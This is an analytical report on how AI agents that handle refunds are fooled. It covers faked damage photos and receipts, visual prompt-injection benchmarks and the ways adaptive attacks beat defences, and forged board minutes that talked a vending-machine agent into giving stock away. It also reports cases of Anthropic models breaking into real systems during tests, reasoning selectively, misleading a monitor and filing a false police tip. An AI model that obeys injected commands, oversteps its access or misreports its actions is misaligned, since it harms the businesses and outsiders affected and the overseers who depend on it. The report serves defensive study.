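The formulas also treat each claim as a single attempt. In a debate with Tsebelis (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990, *Crime and Punishment*), Bianco argued that the game should be modelled as repeated. If a refund check misses 10% of fakes, and each attempt has an independent chance of success, a sender who tries twice has a 19% chance of getting at least one fake through. With ten attempts, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

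In one of 肖's cases, a clothes seller named Li Ran agreed to refund a buyer who cut up the garment. The buyer sent a photograph in which the cuts were neat zigzags and the garment's bow and pattern were missing. An AI tool flagged the picture as a possible composite. When Li listed everything wrong with it, the buyer dropped the claim, but filed again the next day and asked the platform to step in. Li refused again, but the platform paid.

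Retries can be more dangerous than the 65% figure suggests, because the sender may learn something from each refusal. Li's list of faults would have helped the buyer make a better picture. On the other hand, the attempts may not be independent if the sender keeps using the same file.

An agent should also remember whether a sender's previous evidence failed a check. In the earlier refund example, a photograph that passes the check has a 0.58% chance of being false. If the same customer's previous photograph failed, the two results cancel out and the chance returns to 5%. This assumes that the check's errors are independent and that cheats are no more likely than honest customers to try again. If cheats try again more often, the chance is higher than 5%.

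Making each attempt cost money would also help. A cheat who tries to get $200 past this check gains $20 per attempt on average. If each attempt costs more than that, perhaps because it requires buying another item from a new account, the cheat has no reason to continue.

### Claims that stay under the limit

According to the trade publication Practical Ecommerce, merchants refund cheap goods based on a photograph because shipping and inspecting the goods would cost more than they are worth. Similarly, Sage Intacct's *Sage Expense Management* describes a feature that automatically approves expense reports that are below an amount the company chooses, follow company policy, and contain no duplicate expenses.

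If the limit for checking claims is fixed, fraudsters who learn it can avoid checks by asking for slightly less. In the earlier example, the shop should pay claims below $53 without a check if 5% of photographs are false. If fraudsters start sending $50 claims, the share of fakes among those claims will rise. Once it passes about 5.4%, the shop should check them.

Expense claims may already show this pattern. AppZen, which sells expense-auditing software, found that AI-made fake receipts averaged about $100, compared with $182 for older template-based fakes, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026). AppZen's co-founder, Kunal Verma, told CTMfile, a news site for corporate treasurers, that the amounts are deliberately small enough to avoid review. One employee submitted 45 fake receipts that averaged just under $50.

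The averages alone don't prove intent. A convincing fake used to take editing skills or a paid service. Now it takes a minute and is free, so people may find even a lunch receipt worth faking. A cluster of fakes just below each company's limit would be stronger evidence that people were deliberately staying under it.

Random audits make the limit less useful to a cheat. If L is $1,800, checking 3% of $50 claims makes faking them unprofitable, but if L is $50, the shop has to check 56%. Staff may only have time for a few audits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover and faces someone who can cheat repeatedly until caught. The inspector's best strategy is to inspect at random times, since a cheat could work around a fixed schedule.

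A shop can also limit the total it pays each sender without a check. If the man who faked the rotten durians used a single account, a 500 yuan limit would have led to a check at about his fourth claim. A $200 limit would have stopped the employee with 45 receipts at about the fifth. But the 1,471 AI-made receipts in AppZen's data came from 745 employees, an average of about two receipts and $199 per employee. Such a limit would therefore miss many people who cheat once or twice. It would also miss anyone who can open new accounts, unless the shop links accounts by payment card or address.

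### How common are faked photographs and receipts?

AI-made receipts are a fast-growing share of the fraudulent documents that AppZen flags. The share rose from zero in March 2025 to about 14% that September, according to ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025), which relayed a *Financial Times* report, and reached 70.8% by mid-May 2026. Better detection of AI images could explain part of the rise. Verma said that fake receipts of all kinds are still an extremely small percentage of those employees submit.

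A survey for Emburse, another expense software company, suggests that the practice is much more common. PYMNTS reports that four in ten US employees surveyed had used AI to make a fake receipt. Of those surveyed, 19% had invented a purchase, 15% had inflated a real one and 6% had recreated a receipt they had lost. The company may still owe the last group the money, so an agent that rejects every AI-made receipt would refuse some valid claims.

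The evidence on damage photographs consists mostly of individual cases. *AI Refund Scam* (Song, 2026) reports that a customer seeking a full refund sent a Los Angeles pizzeria an AI-made picture of a burnt pizza, and that the owner spotted the fake. Modern Retail reports that another retailer's staff asked a customer for a video of the damage, and the customer claimed to have thrown the item away because there was glass in the box. An honest customer might do the same, so the missing video doesn't show whether the customer was lying.

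Counts of fake claims are harder to find. The fraud detection company Forter reported a 15% rise in refund claims with AI-doctored images (Gülen, 2025, *Retailers struggle to spot AI-doctored images in refund requests*), but a shop cannot work out from that rise what share of its claims are fake. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Product Images Used for Fraudulent Refunds in China* (2025) records significant losses to sellers, especially on low-value items. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2026) describes a surge in such claims and reports that the authorities have launched detection tools.

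US regulators are still gathering evidence on a related problem, false claims for the refunds or replacements that companies offer when they recall a product. In April 2026, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2026) asked companies and the public how widespread these claims are and how to reduce them without making it harder for consumers to get what they are owed. The request specifically mentions fake submissions made with AI, according to *When Recalls Go Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Foley & Lardner. The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) replied that recall fraud poses a severe risk to its members and may involve AI-made photographs of defective goods.

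## How do images and screens mislead agents?

A genuine photograph from an honest customer can still mislead an agent. One reason is that software often shrinks a large image before a model processes it, which removes fine detail. If a digit on a receipt is 20 pixels tall and the software cuts the image to a quarter of its height, the digit will be five pixels tall, and an 8 may look the same as a 3. Small print at the foot of a warranty may disappear. The model can still give a fluent answer, so the shop may get no warning that the text was unreadable.

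Agents that work from screenshots can also press the wrong button. Many choose where to click by estimating a position on the screen, and a small error may put the click on the neighbouring button. In a refund system, the agent could refund a whole order instead of one item.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks. Astra scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 27.4% that Astra missed probably includes poor planning and unfinished work as well as misread screens, so it doesn't show how often Astra misreads a screen.

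OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has figures for mistakes with consequences. The company gave its models tasks in realistic email, messaging, sales and project management software, with ambiguous instructions and items that were easy to confuse. Every task had a safe way to finish. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a policy that tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval:

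| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome, no policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any unintended outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, no policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, so the rates in everyday work should be lower. The policy helped the older model much more than the newer one, which already made fewer mistakes.

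An agent may also report a refund that never went through. OpenAI tested models on coding tasks chosen because they tempt models to be dishonest. GPT-5.6 Sol made false claims about completed actions, tools or verification about four times as often as Astra. When the models were given a question that needed a web search but had no working search tool, Sol failed to mention the problem about ten times as often as Astra. Neither test involved reading a screen, but both suggest that a shop should confirm a refund in its payment records rather than rely on the agent's report.

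### How a picture can carry a command

Visual prompt injection works because a model processes images and text together. Software splits the user's request into short pieces of text and the image into small squares, then turns each piece and each square into a list of numbers for the model. A request to approve a refund may therefore affect the model in much the same way whether the shop typed it or a customer wrote it on a box shown in the image.

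Developers can label the user's message and train the model to give it priority, which makes the model less likely to follow a command in a picture but doesn't rule it out. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) say these attacks succeed because language models can't reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted data. A database, by contrast, can keep a customer's text separate from its own commands, so that the text never runs as a command.

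Screens make the problem harder. In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a phone agent sees an app as pixels, so it can't reliably tell the app's own buttons from a stranger's review. The agent can't ignore all the text on the screen either, because it needs the order number, the error message and the label on the "Pay" button.

### Commands in plain view

The simplest attack is to write the command where the agent will see it. For *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) built 306 test pages imitating Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. Each contained a malicious instruction in a pop-up, a chat message or an email. A person would usually notice these instructions, but the researchers assumed that the user had handed over the task and wasn't watching.

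On the three sites with pop-ups, browser agents tested with six models attempted the attacker's task in at least 94.7% of runs. They completed it in 49% to 100% of runs, depending on the model and the site. On email, they completed it in 30% to 50% of runs.

The software around the model seemed to affect how often attacks succeeded. On the Amazon pages, Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed every attack when it ran in a browser framework without special protection. In Anthropic's computer-use system, which had defences against injection, it completed 31.7% of attacks. The malicious tasks differed between the two systems, so the defences may not explain the whole gap.

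Attacks also worked better when the malicious task resembled the one the user had assigned. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 96.67% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in 16.67% when the user had asked for a summary. This suggests that refund agents may be vulnerable, because a planted request for a payment looks like their normal work.

An attacker needs some control over what a site displays to show pop-ups. Liao and colleagues limited their attacker to places where anyone can write, such as forum comments, chat messages and shared files. They matched the planted text to the help a user might be looking for, such as instructions for installing software. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three runs. Across 864 test cases, the average success rate ranged from 7.6% against OpenAI's Operator agent to 66.2% against GPT-4o.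 Operator did well partly because it asked a person to confirm risky steps. When they simulated an inattentive person who approved everything, the attack success rate against Operator rose to 30.9%.

They then gave newer models 50 of the most effective attacks and made each agent find its own way to the page with the planted text:

| Agent | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 50% |
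| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% |

Sonnet 3.7 did not reach the planted text in 15 of its 50 runs. When the researchers placed the text directly on the page, all 50 attacks succeeded. Opus 4.5 rarely failed to navigate to the text, so more attacks reached it and succeeded. Opus 4.6 was just as capable, but it recognised the attack in 25 cases and was fooled in the other 25. Better navigation can therefore make an agent less safe unless it also gets better at recognising attacks. The researchers picked attacks that had already worked well, so typical success rates would be lower.

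Guo and colleagues tested phone agents with 1,111 screenshots from ten apps, in which they replaced a comment, review or similar text with a lure in the app's own style. Five models took the attacker's chosen action in 23.0% to 30.2% of cases. How realistic a screenshot looked had almost no correlation with whether the attack worked (−0.03). A filter that removes crude-looking fakes would therefore do little to stop these attacks.

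### Commands that people cannot see

Some attackers hide instructions in images so that people won't see them. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, cite earlier work that used faint text in screenshots, small or low-contrast instructions in medical images, and text that becomes visible only after software shrinks the picture. Resizing can also remove words that a person could read. An employee who opens the original file to check what the agent saw may find nothing wrong.

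Other attacks use no words at all. The attacker adjusts the pixels of an ordinary-looking image until it causes a particular model to write a particular command. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, tested such images on five open models, with goals such as copying a private key, changing a settings file or stopping a service. They ran 600 cases and recorded how far each attack got:

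| Model | Model wrote the command | Software recognised it as an action | Attack had its intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All five | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

Most attacks influenced the model's output but failed before they changed anything on the computer. Some models wrote malformed commands, some kept inspecting the page and some clicked in the wrong place. UI-TARS wrote the attacker's command every time but never managed to carry it out. These attacks failed because the agents weren't skilled enough to complete them, so more may succeed as agents improve.

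The attack also has demanding requirements. Liu and colleagues prepared each image using the same model they were attacking, which an outsider can't do directly with a closed model. In a separate test, the image produced the target command in 11 of 12 attempts when it was in its original place on the page, but in none of 96 attempts when it was placed elsewhere.

In one successful attack, the agent copied a file for the attacker and then went back to its user's task. A finished task is therefore poor evidence that the agent did nothing else.

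Robots and vehicles that use similar models to read signs may be vulnerable to the same kinds of attack, because the models process camera images much as they process screenshots. Written words would probably threaten them more than altered pixels, since a moving camera rarely captures an image from the exact position the attacker planned for.

### Pop-ups that look ordinary

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, to test agents on screens that contain no plainly malicious command for a defence to find. Each page shows a familiar type of pop-up, which asks the agent to prove it is human, sign in, or allow something such as notifications. Clicking the button starts a malicious download or opens either a fake sign-in page or a page that asks for permission. The address behind the button is in the page's code, but the screenshot doesn't show it.

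The benchmark's 360 pages combine ten websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Walmart, with six pop-ups, three malicious outcomes and two kinds of agent. *Computer-use agents* see only a screenshot. *Browser-use agents* also get a list of the page's buttons and fields with their labels, but this list doesn't include the addresses.

Zhang and colleagues measured success at three levels:

- *Diversion* means that the agent reaches the attacker's page.
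- *Engagement* means that it clicks, types or otherwise interacts there.
- *Compromise* means that it requests the file, types something into the sign-in form or grants the permission.

Downloads begin with the first click and have no landing page, so they count only towards compromise.

The main target was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The attacker knew the website, the user's task and how the defence worked, including its prompts and decision rules, but had no access to its weights. For each page and defence, the attacker could try up to ten versions of the pop-up and learn from the response each time. An AI model rewrote the pop-up and could change the wording and some of the background, but not the user's task or the button's destination.

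On average, an attacker who adapted the pages to the defences did about as well as one who faced no defence. With no defence, the standard pages compromised the browser-use agent in 89.3% of runs and the computer-use agent in 92.0%. The adapted pages compromised the browser-use agent in an average of 91.99% of runs across 11 defences, and the computer-use agent in an average of 91.87% across ten.

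Four of the defences differ in how they work. WARD-2B is a model that classifies pages as malicious or harmless. SnapGuard measures visual features of the screenshot and looks for phrases that call for an action. DeAction compares each proposed action with the user's task, and In-Context Defense shows the agent examples of careful reasoning. Their compromise rates were:

| Defence | Browser-use, standard pages | Browser-use, adapted pages | Computer-use, standard pages | Computer-use, adapted pages |
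|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

SnapGuard's early success was partly luck, because nearly all its alarms came from a check of image complexity that plain borders around the browser screenshots happened to trigger. DeAction interrupted 43 of 60 browser-use runs on harmless pages, but only 5 of 60 computer-use runs.

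The same defences did much better against the openly malicious pop-ups from VPI-Bench, where WARD-2B, SnapGuard and DeAction all cut the browser-use agent's compromise rate to zero.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. It then stopped every standard attack, but its false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent. If 10 of every 1,000 pop-ups that a computer-use agent sees were malicious, the retrained detector would flag all 10 and about 385 harmless ones, so about 97% of its alarms would be false.

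Pages that had worked against Qwen also worked, unchanged, against two other open models. For Gemma-4-12B, the average compromise rate was 84.1% as a browser-use agent and 92.2% as a computer-use agent. For Muse-Glimmer-30B, the rates were 94.7% and 83.9%. Zhang and colleagues didn't attack any of the strongest commercial models, which might resist better. They also limited the attacker to ten attempts, and a more persistent attacker could do better.

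### Why do attack rates range from 0% to over 90%?

AI companies report much lower rates for their newest models. The figures below come from OpenAI's system card and from accounts of Anthropic's system cards in VentureBeat, The Decoder and *Prompt Injection Robustness*:

| Model | Test | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer screens, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
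| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer screens, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer screens, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer screens | 1 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 8.5% |

Gray Swan is a security company that tests AI models. Opus 5 dates from July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models in November. An earlier comparison by Anthropic, on another benchmark, found success rates after 100 attempts of up to 75.6% for Google's models and 4.8% for Mythos Preview.

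Newer models explain part of the gap between these figures and the academic ones. The rate for a single attempt on computer screens fell from 17.8% for Opus 4.6 to 0.43% for Mythos Preview. Zhang and colleagues mainly targeted a much smaller model, and VPI-Bench tested models from 2025 or earlier.

An agent's resistance to attack also depends on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but some attacks succeeded when it worked with screens. Anthropic notes that browser agents can open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, so an attacker who influences one has many ways to exploit it.

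The number of attempts also affects how often attacks succeed. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would almost always succeed. The actual rate was 78.6%, which suggests that repeated attacks keep failing in some scenarios but succeed quickly in others. A shop whose agent reads pictures from thousands of strangers should therefore pay more attention to the success rate after many attempts than to the rate for one.

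In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attack attempts. If attempts were independent, at least one in 15 would succeed about 3% of the time, well below the 8.5% for Gray Swan's attacks. Companies train models against attacks they know about, so someone else's attacks may be harder to resist.

A small test in which no attack succeeds can also be misleading. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would produce that result one time in twenty.

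The most important difference between the attacks may be what they try to get an agent to do. According to OpenAI, the Gray Swan benchmark tests whether instructions in untrusted content can redirect an agent towards actions such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. AdaptiveVPI's pop-ups instead use a false premise, such as that the agent needs to sign in again. A low score on one kind of attack therefore doesn't guarantee a low score on the other.

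OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). Its own results have improved a lot since then, but 8.5% is still too high for an agent that can make large payments without another check.

### When looking again doesn't help

An agent that doubts a screenshot might zoom in, think for longer or ask a second model to look. Whether this helps depends on where the missing information is. If software shrank a receipt until the digits blurred, the original file still contains them, and a close-up at full size can show whether a digit is an 8 or a 3.

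Looking again can't help if the screenshot never contained the answer. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a sign-in button is malicious. By Bayes' rule:

odds after looking = odds before × P(this screenshot | malicious) / P(this screenshot | genuine)

If the attacker copies a genuine pop-up exactly, the agent is equally likely to see the same screenshot whether the pop-up is genuine or fake, so the screenshot doesn't change the odds. Looking at it a second time can't help the agent decide. A detector that uses only the screenshot must either let both pop-ups through or block both.

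An agent can check a button by reading the address behind it and comparing that address with the ones the site normally uses. Having the address somewhere in the data isn't enough. WARD can read a page's code as well as its screenshot, yet WARD-2B still let 87.0% of the standard attacks on the browser-use agent succeed.

Before examining a picture more closely, an agent can ask whether the picture would look different if the premise were false. A photo of a cracked vase would normally look different if the vase were intact, but it would look the same whether or not the shop had already refunded the buyer. The agent can only confirm the refund from the payment records.

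## What happens when evidence is passed on by someone else?

An agent often has to act on a message about a photograph rather than the photograph itself. Suppose a customer sends a shop a picture of a vase with a mark that could be a crack or a scratch in the glaze. A warehouse clerk sends a screenshot to a support agent with the note "looks cracked, hard to tell". The support agent shortens this to "warehouse confirmed damage", and a refund agent reads the summary and issues the refund.

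Nobody in this chain lied, but the refund agent has lost four things it could have used:

- **The original file.** A screenshot may be less sharp than the photo, and it lacks the details that a camera stores with each picture. The refund agent has neither, so it can't zoom in or compare the file with earlier claims.
- **The date.** The customer may have taken the photo a year ago, but the summary carries today's date.
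- **The source.** The summary suggests that someone at the warehouse examined the vase. In fact, the only evidence came from the person asking for money.
- **The doubt.** "Hard to tell" has become "confirmed".

The clerk's doubt alone could change the agent's decision. If the clerk saw a 30% chance that the vase was only scratched, paying the $200 claim has an expected loss of $60, so the agent should abstain, which costs $10. But if the agent takes "confirmed" to mean a 1% chance of error, it expects to lose only $2 by paying, so it pays.

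The *provenance* of a piece of evidence is the record of where it came from and how it was changed. Evidence can keep its provenance when it is forwarded, since the clerk and the support agent could both have attached the original file and the clerk's exact words. But people and agents summarise to save space, and they can easily cut a source or a doubt because the main claim still reads well without it.

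### One claim repeated three times

Suppose the support agent also sends its summary to a fraud-screening agent and a billing agent, and each repeats it in its own report. The refund agent then receives three messages saying the damage is genuine, all based on one photograph and one unsure clerk.

In this example, the photograph has a 5% chance of being false, and each of three reviewers is right 90% of the time. If all three examined it independently and judged it genuine, the chance that it is false would fall to less than 0.01%. If only one had examined it and the other two had repeated that reviewer's finding, the chance would be 0.58%, the same as after a single check. The expected loss on a $5,000 claim would then be about $29 instead of 36 cents.

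The refund agent may not notice the repetition, because each agent probably worded its report differently. It should ask where each report came from and count the original sources instead of the messages.

### The vending machine and the forged minutes

In mid-November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* let an AI agent run a vending machine in its newsroom. Anthropic had proposed the experiment, and a startup called Andon Labs set it up. The agent, Claudius, ordered stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. It had no sensors, so it relied on people to tell it what was happening. The journalist Joanna Stern described the results in an article that To Vima republished.

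Nearly 70 journalists had access to the chat, and some of them set out to trick the agent. After more than 140 messages, the reporter Katherine Long persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a day of free goods. Her colleague Rob Barry then told it that it had broken a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it bought and gave away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine. It was soon more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

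After a week, Anthropic introduced a newer model and a second agent, Seymour Cash, to supervise Claudius as its chief executive. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius turned down requests for lower prices.

Long came back with a PDF that appeared to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation registered in Delaware, with a mission that included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. She also produced minutes of a board meeting that never happened. The minutes named people in the Slack channel as directors and recorded votes to suspend Seymour's approval powers and stop all for-profit sales. Claudius relayed this to Seymour, who discussed it with Claudius and accepted it, and everything became free again.

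Stern doesn't give a separate cost for the forged documents. The loss of more than $1,000 came before them, when people talked Claudius into giving things away.

Seymour's agreement added little to the evidence, because Seymour had relied on the same forged documents and a conversation with an agent that had already passed them on. Asking the supposed directors wouldn't have helped either, because they were in the newsroom that wanted free snacks.

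The agents could have settled the matter with one message to Andon Labs, at an address they had before the experiment began. Andon had set up the business and would have known whether it had a board. Delaware's company register would have been a weaker check. It might have shown that no such company existed, but it couldn't have shown whether a real company's board had voted.

Anthropic and Andon suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its context window, the text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer guardrails than its public models. Both could have made Claudius easier to fool than a typical shop's agent.

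### Who can pass on an approval?

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. It says that if an agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved the action, not as the approval itself. It also says that authority can't grow as agents delegate work to each other. For example, an agent that may approve refunds of up to $50 can't authorise another agent to pay $5,000.

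The constitution also says Claude should confirm consequential approvals against other available information, especially when an action is harmful or irrevocable. Claude should also be sceptical when someone claims special authority or urgency.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document for its own models, gives no authority by default to instructions in quoted text, attached files, images or tool outputs. A model should treat such instructions as information unless someone with authority has told it to follow them.

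Under either company's rule, an agent would treat Long's minutes only as a report of a vote. That stops it from obeying a document just because the document looks official, but the agent still has to work out whether the report is true. It could ask the person who supposedly gave the approval, though people sometimes approve things without reading them. The vending machine experiment began before Anthropic published the constitution, so it doesn't show how well models follow the rule.

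### When the false premise comes from the people in charge

An agent can also receive a false premise from the people it has most reason to trust. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a piece of secret information in a fictional setting. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. It believed this because it had misunderstood its arrangement with Irregular, the company that built the tests, but the machines were online.

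In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' values. It wrote that the models had "arguably reasonably" believed that the real systems were simulations. Security tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence that a test has gone wrong.

The three models reacted differently to signs that they were online. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then talked itself out of the concern. It did so partly because the computers showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the scene. An unreleased research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

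In September, Anthropic revised this account and added a fourth incident. It now found two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, in which a model keeps working on a task even though this could cause harm.

To test for bias, Anthropic showed each tool result that Mythos 5 had seen to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly judged only about 1% that way during the incident. For the research model, during the period when it was considering the question, the figures were 66% for the fresh copies and 31% for the model in its original run.

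Some of this gap may be reasonable, because the fresh copies saw only the evidence, while Anthropic had also told the original models that everything was simulated. But the models should trust that statement less as contrary evidence builds up. Suppose a model starts out 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees ten independent signs that are each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, it should then be only about 50% sure.

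Mythos 5's actions are harder to defend. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan and added evidence that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, with or without the added evidence. A direct statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

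In one replay, Mythos 5 said that it wouldn't take the step against a real target. When Anthropic asked how likely it was that the target was real, it answered 5%. Anthropic then asked why it was continuing, and it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less without any new evidence. A 5% chance that the target is real can be enough reason to stop and check when a mistake would harm an outside company, so the model should have done that instead of lowering its estimate.

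Opus 4.7 had a different false premise. It usually said that its target was a real company but that it had permission to access it. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, it admitted every time that nobody had. A record showing that the company was years old barely changed how often it acted against the target (69% before, 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero.

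The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* places more of the blame on the test setup. It calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain, where the environment accidentally misled the models. This explains how the false belief began, and Anthropic agrees that properly isolating the machines would have prevented the incidents. It doesn't explain why Mythos 5 carried on despite saying the target might be real, or why Opus 4.7 never asked about permission.

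The false premise could also have misled a monitor. Anthropic ran an AI monitor over the Mythos 5 transcript, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A shop that uses a second agent to review refunds should probably show that agent the photograph and the order before the first agent's explanation.

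Agents also need a working way to abstain. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed. It tried seven more times before the session ended, and in the meantime broke into another organisation's system. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used the command in every replay, within four turns of losing its original target.

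In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right in this case, so the test may overstate how often they would cause real harm.

### A false tip to the police

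An agent can also produce false evidence that other people have to check. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the Philadelphia police department's website for unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in the area at the time. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

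ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and homicide investigators never received it. The police didn't explain why it was marked as spam, so it isn't clear that anyone checked the claim itself. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out filling in forms.

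A detective who received the tip could have tried to contact the witness and found that there wasn't one. That check would have worked no matter how convincing the tip's wording was.

### What incident reports leave out

These cases show that forwarded evidence can mislead agents, but not how often it does. Agents that reject forged documents rarely make the news, and nobody has counted those rejections.

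Anthropic's July report covered 141,006 test runs, and in six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model broke into real systems. A shop would want to know how often an agent acts on a false premise when it has one, but this rate doesn't measure that, because most of the runs probably never put a real target within the model's reach. The July review also missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic identified it in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

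Records can also lack the details that matter most. *Incident 1313*, the AI Incident Database's public entry for the vending machine, is based on a single news report. It uses the report's publication date as the incident date because the report doesn't give the date the losses began. The entry's summary includes the zero prices and bad purchases but not the forged PDF or minutes, so someone searching the summaries for forged documents could miss the case.

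### Experiments with false reports

Researchers who plant the false evidence themselves can count the failures as well as the successes. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) simulated a mining settlement where five agents fetched water and hauled ore. In most tests the agents were fixed programs, not language models, and none used images. A central ledger accepted an action only if it was possible in the simulated world.

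The researchers sent all five agents the same false claim about a batch of ore that had never existed. They changed only how the agents treated the sender, and ran each version three times:

| Treatment of the sender | Futile actions in each run |
|---|---|
| Trusted | 961, 837, 877 |
| Believed without any test of trust | 884, 992, 897 |
| Distrusted | 0, 0, 0 |

The ledger rejected every attempt, so the false claim wasted effort but never entered the settlement's records. A shop's payment system can similarly reject a refund for an order that doesn't exist. It can't detect a false claim that a real order arrived broken, because the payment records would look the same whether or not the item was broken.

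The counts are high partly because the agents were simple programs that could not learn from a refusal. In a separate test, agents competed for a resource that another agent had reserved. The programs ran into the conflict about 41 times per run, while a language model in the same position ran into it one to three times.

The trust test also makes distrust look better than it is, because the distrusting agents never received a true report to reject. What they might have lost is shown by another of the researchers' experiments, in which a tribunal in the settlement had to explain why parts of the mine had collapsed after saboteurs secretly cut the supports. When no tool marks were readable, a tribunal that used the agents' existing beliefs blamed the wrong cause or person in 60 of 102 cases, while a tribunal without those beliefs left all 102 unexplained.

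The researchers then made sure that, wherever possible, an agent had first-hand knowledge of each cutting. The tribunal that could use the agents' beliefs now named more saboteurs correctly in 9 of 11 matched comparisons, and it never named anyone falsely because of a witness's report. A tribunal that ignored all reports would have lost this evidence. However, the witnesses had better information as well as a better source, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

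Keeping a little more provenance also helped. An examiner who already believed that a section of the mine was failing didn't look closely after it collapsed, and so missed the saboteurs' tool marks. The researchers changed one rule so that each warning included the reading it had replaced. The examiner now looked more closely if a section had gone from sound to failing overnight. False attributions fell from 44 to 4 out of 107, and correct ones rose from 35 to 75.

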